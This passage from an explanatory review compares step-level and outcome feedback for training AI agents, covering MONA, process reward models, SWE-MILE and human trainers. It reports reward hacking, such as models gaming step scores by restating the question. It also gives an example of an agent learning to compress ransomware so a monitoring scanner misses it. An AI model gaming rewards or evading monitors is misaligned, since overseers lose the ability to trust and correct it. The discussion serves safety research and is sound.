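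Leike and colleagues made their similar assumption only about evaluating outcomes, whereas MONA requires people to evaluate steps before the outcome is known. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who has won a game, but judging a single move mid-game takes years of practice.

The best-known example is a move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like this would be difficult or impossible to get with MONA, because an overseer couldn't have predicted how useful it would be. They argue that AlphaGo could safely surprise people because Go has a perfectly clear definition of winning. When the reward might be wrong, people can't always tell whether a baffling strategy is a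 discovery or a hack.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example is less damaging to MONA than the researchers who proposed it do. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to see the sense in it. A top professional might therefore have approved of it, even if a good amateur wouldn't have. Other discoveries by Go programs, especially in the opening, look bad until one has played out about ten more moves. Ten moves is a small part of a game of around 200, so an overseer who could look that far ahead might approve of those discoveries as well.

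Filan also proposed an experiment to measure how much better a program can become than the one approving its moves. A Go program would learn under MONA, with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur. Lindner liked the idea and guessed that the learner might reach a clearly superhuman level without finding every brilliant move. The theorem guarantees only that it would be no worse than the amateur-level program.

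Go may be a favourable case, because experts can test their judgements against thousands of finished games. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that the most gifted people tend to go into mathematics because others can check their work, and avoid philosophy and long-term strategy, where their work is hard to judge. Byrnes thinks this is part of the explanation, though enjoying mathematics may be another. If the commenter is right, it will be hardest to use approval to improve on the trainer's strategies in long-horizon planning, where better strategies would be especially useful.

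### How much to let the agent do before judging it

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak and too limited in their uses to justify the loss of performance. They advised developers to rely on monitoring first, but also explained how it can backfire. For example, an agent told to make money might discover that it can send people ransomware, and a scanner might catch the malicious code. If the developer then penalizes the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner detects such code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would be rewarded for compressing the code only if that looked useful to the overseer in its own right, and there is no reason why it should.

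For developers who use MONA, much of the trade-off depends on how much work counts as one step. Lindner described to Filan a research agent that would work for an hour instead of a day before an overseer judged whether its approach was sound. Longer steps give the agent more room to find methods its overseer wouldn't have thought of, but also more room to cheat before the overseer checks its work.

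Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. That step might be long for a weak agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it may have to be short for an agent with strongly superhuman abilities, and that nobody will know exactly how short.

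## Do step-by-step scores help language models with long tasks?

Developers can train a language model on judgements of each step in its written work, which is called process supervision, or on a judgement of the final result only, which is called outcome supervision. Researchers have compared the two since 2022, first on school mathematics and later on software and research tasks that can take a hundred steps or more. These comparisons are the largest practical test so far of whether step-level judgement helps with long tasks, although people now make few of the judgements.

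Developers usually use the judgements to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict them, much as TAMER learns to predict key presses. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution is right, and a process reward model scores each step. Developers can use either to pick the best of many solutions or to train the language model itself.

### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used primary-school math word problems. Annotators read each of the model's solutions next to a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model didn't need annotators, because a program can compare a final answer with the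 known one.

The researchers then further trained a language model that had already learned to imitate human solutions. With the outcome reward model, the language model wrote 96 complete solutions to a problem, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one. With the process reward model, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there, like a myopic agent.

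| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Both reward models helped a lot, but the one trained on human step labels had no clear advantage. The outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on. Presumably, checking whether the steps make sense is the easiest way to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. A version trained only on whether its answers were right, with no human solutions to imitate and no reward model, made mistakes in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer.

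A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and far more feedback. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Choosing from a large pool of solutions for each test problem, their process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

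The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier tie occurred because Uesato and colleagues had only a few step labels, which work about as well as a lot of outcome labels.

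However, Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment is good evidence that step judgements help to recognise a sound solution, but it doesn't show that they help a model learn to write one.

### Why a line of algebra is easy to judge

One of the solutions that Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers turns *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 into 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), and then into 5*x* = 6*x* − 14. A labeller can check the second step just by multiplying out 2(3*x* − 7), without knowing how the solution ends. If every line follows from the earlier ones, the answer must be right. A step to the left in the key errand is better or worse than a step to the right, rather than valid or invalid, and which it is depends on where the key is.

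In mathematics, judges can therefore skip most of the forecasting that makes long tasks hard to teach. The labellers in these studies also had help with the rest. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the final answer.

But a solution can be free of mistakes and still make little progress. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark a step "positive" if it was correct, reasonable, easy to check and made progress towards the solution, "neutral" if it met all of these conditions except progress, and "negative" otherwise. In the first phase, labellers chose among possible next steps, and the solution continued from a step they had approved. It often got stuck in a long series of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress".

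When the reward model later ranked finished solutions, it did best if it counted neutral steps as good. This makes sense because a finished solution has already reached an answer and only needs to be checked for mistakes. The reward model multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so one bad step could give the whole solution a low score. Averaging the probabilities would have been too lenient. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the average is 99%, but the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%.

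### Scoring a step by its progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure how much the step helps. They take a second model, which they call the prover, and have it finish the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The score is the change in the prover's success rate:

*A*^μ = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

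where μ is the prover's policy. This is the advantage of the step for the prover. Restating the question is a correct step, but it gets about 0. A step with a mistake in it can get a positive score if it leads the prover to a good approach.

The choice of prover matters a lot. One way to get a stronger prover is to let the same model try *K* times and keep a correct answer if there is one, which raises a success rate of *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For example, if a model would solve a problem 10% of the time before a certain step and 20% after it, four tries would raise those rates to about 34% and 59%.

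| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A very strong prover succeeds whether or not the step was good, and a very weak one fails either way, so the scores are close to 0 and the model learns very little from them. In their search experiments, Setlur and colleagues got the best results with a prover that used the best of four attempts.

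The same is true of the errand if success means opening the door within 20 steps. A prover that always heads for the door succeeds after a first step in either direction, and one that always goes right fails after either, so both provers give both steps a score of 0. But a prover that moves at random can show which way to go, even though it is bad at the errand, because a first step to the left raises its chance of success and a first step to the right lowers it.

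Setlur and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics. They trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on the outcome plus a progress score, and the smaller model was the better prover for training both. These models were over 7% more accurate than models trained on outcomes alone, and they learned about six times as fast. Earlier attempts to compute step scores automatically had improved on outcome scores by only 1 or 2%.

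When models were trained with a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, rather than the change in that chance, they only rephrased the question. This is another example of a positive circuit, because every harmless restatement receives the same high score.

People in this experiment supplied the problems and the correct answers, but they did not judge any steps. The prover looked ahead from each step by trying to finish the solution. Its scores are therefore not useful for judging a step that only a more capable solver could build on.

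### How much the final result reveals about a step

If a program can turn outcomes into useful step scores, the outcomes must contain more information about the steps than one might expect. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, worked out when this is so. Suppose a developer has recordings of *n* attempts at a task with *H* steps, and each attempt has only a total score. The developer looks for a reward for every state and action such that the rewards along each attempt add up to its total. The developer then trains on these rewards as though somebody had judged every step. Leaving out constants, the error in the predicted return of a policy is at most

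*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

where |*R*| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the probability that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the recordings contain that action in that state.

Surprisingly, errors on different steps don't simply cancel out and go unnoticed. If many attempts reach the same state by different routes and then diverge, rewards that are wrong before that state will match some of the totals but not others.

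Jia and colleagues proved that the recordings only need to cover individual steps, whereas older analyses required them to cover whole attempts. The difference is large in the 1,000-step job from earlier, in which sloppy work on one step doesn't affect the next. If the recordings come from an agent that chooses at random, half of them contain careful work on any given step, so *C* is only 2 for an agent that is always careful. But only one attempt in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be careful from start to finish.

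They conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. But under their bound, the number of attempts can grow with the cube of the horizon, so a task ten times as long might need a thousand times as many.

The result is also less reassuring for language models than it looks. If the state is the entire text so far, then once two solutions differ they never reach the same state again, and covering the last state means covering the whole text. Jia and colleagues note that their notion of coverage then becomes essentially the old one.

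Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, comes to a much gloomier conclusion by making different assumptions. Emadi treats texts that mean the same thing as one state, and assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. If a fraction η of the difference survives each step, the number of attempts needed to tell from final results whether step *t* was good is at least about

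1/(η^(*H*−*t*) · Δ²)

where Δ² measures how different the two cases were to begin with. With Δ² = 0.1 and a million attempts, final results can be informative about steps up to about 110 before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Repeated attempts from the same point help less than one would hope, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

The two results don't contradict each other. Jia and colleagues assume that the recordings cover the relevant steps well, whereas Emadi says that in *The Critical Horizon* the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the length of the task. Jia and colleagues also let each step add its own reward to the total, while in Emadi's analysis a step affects the result only through the state it leaves behind.

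How worrying the blurring is depends on its cause. Later steps may repair an early mistake. In that case, a developer who only wants right answers loses little by missing it. With Emadi's numbers and η = 0.9, a mistake 100 steps before the end changes the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. (A developer who wants sound reasoning would still want to know.)

The other possibility is that later steps usually go wrong anyway. Suppose a single mistake ruins a 100-step solution and the model gets each later step right 90% of the time. A correct first step then leads to success about three times in 100,000, and an incorrect one never does, so the final results are almost useless for judging the first step. If the model gets each later step right 99% of the time, a correct first step leads to success 37% of the time, and a few attempts are enough to see the difference. Step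 judgements are most valuable while the model is still bad at the rest of the task.

Emadi recommends judging the work at intermediate checkpoints. But the number of checkpoints has to rise almost in proportion to the length of the task to keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially.

A learner that trains on recordings also doesn't have to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient method for agents that must gather their own experience, but proves a worst-case exponential gap between learning from outcomes and learning from feedback on each step.

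*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much models learn about individual steps from final results. The researchers rewarded models only for correctly judging whether a whole attempt had succeeded, then asked them to find the first wrong step. On agent tasks, the training improved accuracy by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that reason at length and by 2.5 points for one that doesn't. These gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics. A wrong answer in mathematics usually follows from a wrong line, but an agent can fail because it never looked something up, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

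### Which step scores are safe to add up

Jia and colleagues also proved that the advantage function of *any* policy is a valid process reward. An agent that maximises the sum of these advantages ends up with the best policy for the original task, even if the advantages come from a policy that performs very badly. By the performance difference lemma, the sum is on average the agent's return minus the other policy's return. The agent can't change the other policy's return, so maximising the sum also maximises its own average return.

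This extends the earlier result about *A*\* and is consistent with the finding that some provers are useless, because the theorem describes where learning will end up if it succeeds, while the choice of prover affects how long that takes. For instance, with advantages from an agent that always goes right, the learner in the errand still gets no hint until it has wandered next to the key.

Action values don't have this guarantee. Jia and colleagues built a task in which an agent that maximises the sum of some policy's *Q* loses at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. They point out that developers of language models often use *Q* this way.

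According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), maximising step scores leads to the best outcome if and only if, at every point, the actions with the highest total of present and future scores are also the best ones for the outcome. A tie can break this condition, as it did for the agent that had no preference between opening the door and standing in front of it. Scores that rate each step separately can easily fail to meet the condition.

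### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. It solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for the company's previous model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons why they failed.

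It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step is correct, since automatic labelling may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. The team also found that a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes additional resources.

The paper gives no measurements for process reward models, and the team says its own failures don't show that the approach can't work. The paper also reports reward hacking with another learned reward model, which scored how helpful whole replies were. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the language model got worse at programming problems. This supports the third reason in general terms, but it isn't evidence about step scores.

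Still, R1 showed that a developer with many problems and a reliable way to check the answers can train a strong reasoner without anyone judging its steps. DeepSeek's team says this works much less well for open-ended writing, which has no short answer to check.

### Agents that take a hundred steps

Interest in step scores returned with agents that edit software, browse websites or do research, because agents learn slowly from a single verdict after a hundred actions. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report some of the clearest numbers in *SWE-MILE*, where agents fix bugs in real software projects. Each bug has tests that fail at first and should pass once it is fixed, and many others that already pass and should keep passing. In ordinary outcome training, the agent learns only whether all the tests pass at the end.

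Cui and colleagues instead run the tests after every edit and calculate a potential for the current state of the code:

Φ = (share of failing tests now fixed) − 0.1 if anything has broken − 0.5 × (share of working tests now broken)

Each step's score is 0.2 times the change in Φ, and it is added to the outcome reward. Suppose a bug makes four tests fail while 100 others pass. An edit that fixes one failing test scores 0.05. If it also breaks a passing test, it scores only 0.029. A later edit that repairs that test scores the remaining 0.021, so breaking a test and then repairing it adds nothing to the total.

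The method also rewards preparation. The agent gets a small reward for finding and opening the files that matter, and each step gets 18% of the next step's score and smaller shares of the scores after that. A search that leads to a successful edit ten steps later therefore gets some credit, even though the search itself fixed nothing.

The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on two sets of test tasks. All the trained agents started from the same model.

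| Training signal | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.6 | 30.8 |
| Final tests only | 58.2 | 33.9 |
| Final tests and rules about using tools properly | 57.9 | 34.1 |
| Final tests and a model's scores against a checklist | 60.5 | 36.6 |
| Final tests and changes in intermediate tests (*SWE-MILE*) | 63.8 | 39.3 |

(These are results for a fairly weak model. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0 and 79.2 on the same tasks.)

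Part of *SWE-MILE*'s lead over final tests comes from other changes to the training method. When Cui and colleagues removed only the progress scores, performance fell to 59.4 and 34.7, so the scores added between 4 and 5 points. Without them, the agents also took about 115 turns per bug instead of about 80. The scores for tests mattered more than the scores for finding files. When the researchers gave either kind too much weight, the agents did worse, possibly because they stopped exploring.

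Rules about tool use added almost nothing, which fits the distinction between correct and useful steps, since an agent can call every tool properly and make no progress. Checklist scores helped, but less than running the tests. These scores come from *SWE-TRACE* (2026), in which a reward model rates the agent's work against criteria for the task.

Results from other kinds of work are similar. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents did better with step scores than with outcomes alone, reaching 78.73% and 64.84% on two benchmarks. Training on outcomes alone stalled after about 200 updates, when the agents had largely stopped varying what they tried. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a model judge each turn by what happened immediately afterwards and adds the average of its judgements to the outcome reward. The paper cites earlier gains from this combination in text games,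 coding and operating a computer through its screen.

Like the trainer in the errand example, designers of step scores still have to recognize that a step is useful before they can reward it. *ZeroVLN* (2026) trains agents to navigate to a target, and warns that a reward for getting closer doesn't account for the value of stopping to look around. It therefore adds a reward for spotting relevant objects, up to a limit.

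Hidden facts also make steps hard to score. *WebOperator* (2025) scores possible actions on a website before the agent takes any. The scores have to be based on the instruction and the pages seen so far, because the agent may not have access to the site's database or the browser's cookies.

Scoring steps afterwards is one way to avoid the need for foresight. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a critic model that reads an agent's entire search and the correct answer before scoring each turn. *ABSeeker* (2026) works backwards from the answer to assign credit to earlier steps, for agents that can make up to 200 tool calls.

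Many developers also give the final check priority over step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) does so because learned step scores can be biased and agents can exploit them, while a trustworthy check of the answer is hard to fool. *AREX* (2026), a research agent, gets its bonus for important steps only if the final result is valid. This protects against steps that merely look good, but a good step in a failed attempt also earns no bonus, and rewarding such steps was one of the main reasons to use step scores.

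### How much of the benefit comes from people

The best evidence for human step judgements is still the 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues, which involved choosing between finished solutions in mathematics. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model on human step labels, the results were no better than with outcome labels. Setlur and colleagues, working on mathematics, and Cui and colleagues, working on software, got larger gains from training, but they used scores that a program calculated from answers and tests.

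One reason is the amount of human work required. A single training run for *SWE-MILE* involved 455,362 turns, and having a person judge each one would have taken more than half as many judgements as the whole dataset that Lightman and colleagues used contains. Running the tests automatically added about two seconds per attempt.

People still contribute a great deal in advance by writing the tests and the correct answers. The list of relevant files in *SWE-MILE* can come from an existing fix, so an agent that found a different solution in other files would get no credit for looking there. *WebChain* (2026) goes further and rewards a web agent at each step for matching what a person did in a recording. None of this requires anyone to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar step, because somebody has already finished the task or knows how to recognise success.

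These results therefore support step scores for long tasks much more strongly than they support human step judgements. They also come from tasks with a reliable final check. If that check misses something important, scores calculated from it will reward the steps that lead to the hidden failure, which is why Farquhar and colleagues warn against building approval from outcomes. If nobody can write a test for a goal, there is no outcome score to divide among the steps.

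## What can people without technical training teach a capable agent this way?

In short games, people who know nothing about machine learning can noticeably speed up an agent's learning within ten minutes, at least if the agent also gets a reward for reaching the goal. An agent that already has broad knowledge of the world may need much less feedback, because it can infer what a person wants from one or two signals. This inference relies on what people usually want, so it is least reliable for a user who wants something unusual.

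### Ten minutes of feedback from 50 people

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 adults train agents on three video games. The trainers knew nothing about the algorithm or the games, and their only instruction was to assess how well the agent was doing. They hovered the mouse over a window to give the agent a score between −1 and 1 at every step. *Pref-GUIDE* later reanalysed these scores.

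The three games were bowling, finding a treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent in a maze. In the mazes, the agent could see only the parts it had explored. It earned 10 points for reaching the treasure or the opponent and lost 1 point for each step. A treasure hunt lasted at most 15 seconds.

With ten minutes of feedback in each maze, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without feedback, and they reached its level in half the training time. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

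But the participants didn't have to convey the goal. The program added their scores to the game's own reward, so the agent would have worked towards the treasure even without their feedback. Zhang and colleagues also tested feedback alone, using an improved version of Deep TAMER, which is TAMER with a neural network. In the mazes, the average success rate across all 50 trainers was up to 40 points lower with this method. The goal reward may not account for the whole difference, because the Deep TAMER agent was also myopic and its trainers gave separate good-or-bad ratings instead of a continuous score.

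People seem to have contributed advice on how to search. After two minutes of feedback, agents in the treasure maze uncovered new areas faster than agents without feedback, though the latter caught up later in training. Everybody knows to look where they haven't looked yet, and the feedback saved the agent the time it would have taken to discover this strategy.

The agents were far-sighted (γ = 0.99) and treated people's scores as reward, a combination that led most of Knox and Stone's simulated cars into endless loops. The game's own reward probably prevented that here. The game subtracts 1 point for each step, and a trainer's score is at most 1, so the two never add up to more than 0. An agent therefore can't gain reward by going in circles, and the only way to get a positive reward in a maze is to reach the target. An agent whose only reward is its trainer's feedback doesn't have this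 protection.

Before the training, each participant took six short cognitive tests, such as rotating shapes in their head, reacting to a change of colour and recognising a maze from a video. The 15 people with the best scores trained better agents on average. The two tests with rotated and interlocking shapes were the best predictors overall, and people with quick reactions tended to train better agents for the chase. These are correlations from fast, spatial games. In the only test of foresight, participants predicted where a moving ball would be one second later, so the results don't show who could judge a step in a task that runs for months.

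### Pooling the trainers

After the participants left, a program that had learned to imitate their scores continued training the agents. In this phase, *Pref-GUIDE* used its comparisons between nearby moments instead of the raw scores. Its agents beat those trained with the original method in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, but did slightly worse in the treasure maze when it came from all 50 people.

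The researchers then combined the trainers' feedback by fitting a separate reward model to each person's comparisons and having all 50 models vote on which of two clips was better. If 35 of the 50 votes went to one clip, its label was 0.7 rather than 1, so the final reward model also learned how much people agreed. This method worked best in every game, and almost as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. In both mazes, it beat a single model trained on everybody's data, which contained conflicting labels for similar clips, and even a reward that experts had designed for exploring and then approaching the target.

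Voting helps when models make independent mistakes. If each model picks the better clip 60% of the time, a majority of 50 would be right about 92% of the time, counting a tie as half right. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that people share. If all 50 trainers mistook the panel in the key errand for an ordinary wall, they would agree that pushing against it was a waste of time. A person who wants an agent to do something personal also has no crowd to ask.

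Neither team states whether the game's own reward stayed on after the people left. Both describe the learned scores as a substitute for the person's, which suggests that the game's reward remained. Even if it was turned off, the agents had already learned from it in the first phase, and *Pref-GUIDE* reused their stored experience. The later improvement is therefore not evidence that an agent can learn a goal from imitated feedback alone.

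### How one signal can stand for a goal

The agents in these games started with almost no knowledge. Suppose instead that the agent in the errand knows what keys and doors are for, and that before any feedback it considers three goals possible: the trainer might want it to open the door (70%), to wait beside it (20%) or to keep away from it (10%), perhaps because somebody is asleep behind it. The agent can treat each piece of feedback as evidence about the goal, using Bayes' rule:

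P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the agent steps right without the key, and the trainer punishes it. A trainer who wants the door open would probably do this, as would one who wants the agent to keep away from the door, so assume each has an 80% chance of punishing the step. Assume a trainer who wants the agent to wait by the door has a 10% chance. The agent then fetches the key and steps right again, and the trainer punishes it again. The chance of this second punishment is 80% if the trainer wants the agent to keep away and 5% under either of the other two goals.

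| | Open the door | Wait by the door | Keep away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After the first punishment | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| After the second punishment | 30% | 1% | 69% |

The first punishment would have taught a TAMER agent only that going right from cell 2 without the key is bad, whereas this agent already has a plan for the whole errand. The feedback fits two of the goals equally well, so the agent picks the one people usually want. That choice is wrong here, but one more punishment corrects it.

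The agent corrects itself more slowly if the true goal is unusual. If it had started by giving a 0.1% probability to keeping away and 79.9% to opening the door, it would put keeping away at only 2% after the second punishment. It would need two more punishments to reach 83%, and by then it would be in cell 3, next to the door. If keeping away were not among the goals it considered, no number of punishments would add it.

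### Corrections in words

Recent robots use language models to make this sort of guess. In FLEX, described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model uses typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to work out which features of the scene matter to the user. In this example, it adds distance to the laptop as a feature, extends this to all electronic devices, and drops an irrelevant bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters.

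In simulation, FLEX learned what the user wanted after one or two corrections and still did well when the objects on the table changed. In a study with 12 people, five with little or no experience of robots, participants thought FLEX understood their intentions better than two simpler systems did. The researchers had told participants which preference to teach and shown them the ideal path, so the study tested whether people can communicate a known preference, not whether they can work out in advance what they will want.

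The same paper warns that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For instance, a user who cares about the laptop but has a waterproof phone would find the robot making pointless detours around the phone. (FLEX used GPT-4o, an old model by now. A newer one would presumably guess common preferences better, but general knowledge can't reveal what one particular user privately wants.)

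Another system, described in *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines words with action. A driver who nudges the steering wheel near a construction zone might want to avoid the cones, change lanes or stay close to a puddle. Adding a remark such as "Stay far from the cones!" makes the reason clear. In the paper's simulations, the program estimated the driver's priorities more accurately after one nudge with a remark than after four nudges alone.

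They then had 15 non-experts correct a simulated car. Combining people's nudges and remarks gave a more accurate estimate than using nudges alone or updating only from the language model's reading of the remark. In simulation, the remarks had been almost enough by themselves because they named what the program was tracking. Real people were often less direct, saying things like "move to the right lane", so the program had to rely more on how they moved the wheel. People found the combined system easier to understand, but not significantly easier to use.

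The timing of a correction is also a clue. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that timing helped a program infer, from the start of a correction, where the person was trying to move a robot's arm, but it helped little in learning the finer requirements of the task. They also cite their own earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot looks more competent, so a capable agent that treated every intervention as a sign of failure would misinterpret some of them.

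### When the guess is wrong or out of date

A language model's first guess about a user's preferences is more useful if feedback can change it. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimates how a user would trade off, say, price against travel time, and a statistical model then updates the estimate from the user's choices. Predicting the choices directly with the language model was never significantly more accurate than this method, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

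In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied two ways for users to correct an agent's guesses about what they want. The agent keeps written notes on each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks before acting, and if it gets something wrong, the user corrects it afterwards. In their example, a user called Kate says her favourite drink is Coke. The agent later brings her a Coke when she is sleepy and learns that she prefers tea at such times. The next time, it brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee.

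Asking questions helps when the agent can detect that it lacks information. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the chance of a mistake, so three questions reduce it to an eighth. But questions don't help when the agent is confident and wrong. After users' preferences changed, an agent that only asked questions got 35.7% of household tasks right, compared with 44.8% for an agent without memory. The question-asking agent relied on its old notes and had stopped asking. Agents that accepted corrections got close to 70%.

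In theory, an agent that accepts corrections needs to make only about one mistake each time a user's preferences change. That is acceptable when the mistake is bringing an unwanted can of Coke, but not when it is sending a message that the user can't take back. The theory also assumes that the correction reveals the right action. The simulated users in these experiments reliably pointed out mistakes, but real people may not bother.

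Real reactions can be hard to interpret even when there are plenty of them. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a language model turn a user's reaction into a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, but only if the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and grudging acceptance don't count. An agent that mistook grudging acceptance for approval would conclude it had guessed the goal correctly and have no reason to ask.

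A user's correction can also be false. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats corrections about facts and procedures as claims that an agent should check against what it observes. Suppose the trainer in the errand says that the panel is just a wall. An agent that took this as an instruction would never find the passage, but it could push the panel to check if it took the statement as a claim. The agent can check facts this way, but not whether the trainer minds about the greenhouse.

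### Other ways to tell an agent what to do

People who want a capable agent to do a long, complicated task don't have to judge it step by step. The table shows how far the main alternatives ease the three difficulties described at the start, assuming the agent can plan for itself.

| Channel | Delayed consequences | Facts the user can't see | Strategies the user doesn't know | What the user has to do |
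|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal in words | Eased | Partly eased | Eased | Say what matters, including the exceptions |
| Comparing short clips | Not eased | Not eased | Not eased | Watch two clips for each judgement |
| Comparing whole attempts | Eased if the consequences show by the end | Eased if the ending reveals them | Eased | Watch two complete attempts |
| Rewarding the result | Eased if the user waits long enough | Eased if the result reveals them | Eased | Recognise success and put up with failures |
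| Approving a plan | Not eased, but the user has time to think | Eased if the plan mentions them | Eased if the plan explains them | Read the plan and notice what is missing |

A user can convey the whole errand in words by saying "open the door", and the agent can work out the route, including one through the passage. The user can even give instructions about things they can't see, such as "if the window is open, shut it first", although they may not be able to check whether the agent did. But it's hard to think of everything that matters. Someone who doesn't know that the passage runs through a greenhouse won't think to add "and don't break any glass".

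People can teach some of this later, by complaining. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system for people with paralysis that turns remarks about an assistive robot into rules. If a user says they feel unsafe when the robot is on their left, the system might write a rule to keep a greater distance on that side and include the reason. Lay users can check a rule like this much more easily than a table of predicted rewards. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains language models on the feedback people give in ordinary conversation.

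Even a few words can carry more information than a score. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with hints such as "more to the left". The agents needed about a fifth as many hints as good-or-bad scores in a billiards game, and almost ten times fewer in a navigation task, though a program rather than a person gave the feedback in these comparisons. The ideal hint points in the direction that raises the action value *Q* fastest, so the trainer still has to know which actions lead to more reward later. In the corridor, "more to the left" is just a correct label for the first step.

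A person comparing two short clips of the errand still has to know about the key to choose correctly. Comparing whole attempts is easier because one ends with the door open, and the person can prefer it without understanding how the agent opened the door.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for rating attempts one at a time rather than comparing them in pairs. A person making a comparison has to watch two clips to provide one piece of information, and can't express that both were bad. Eight people gave their method 100 ratings for each simulated robot task they took on, and reported an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. They chose their own rating scales, with between 4 and 12 levels, and agents trained on their ratings did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ones. But the participants were rating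 short pieces of movement, and watching 100 attempts at an hour-long task would take two and a half working weeks.

Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons. It found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their inventors, so it is often unclear how well these methods would work for the public.

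Scoring the results of a whole attempt requires no foresight and can reflect what happened earlier, but the agent usually needs many attempts. Prior knowledge eases this problem. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026), an agent starts with a guess about the user's preferences from an initial setup and adjusts it after each job using a single score between −1 and 1. The agent can't learn to skip permissions or required confirmations, however much the user likes the results, because these are fixed limits rather than part of the score.

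That kind of limit is useful because a user who rewards results may be rewarding damage they haven't noticed, such as the broken glass in the greenhouse. A user could require the agent to ask before entering any room it hasn't been in, even if the user doesn't know what is in there.

**Plans.** Approving a plan is also a step-level judgement, but it covers a larger step and has the advantage of coming before the agent acts. If the plan for the errand is "push the panel and take the passage to the door", the user learns that there is a passage and can ask where it leads. If the plan is "take the shortest route to the door", they will probably approve it and find out about the glass afterwards. The user still has to predict what the plan will lead to, and an agent trained with rewards for approval may learn to write plans that sound good, much as the shopping chatbot learned to oversell televisions.

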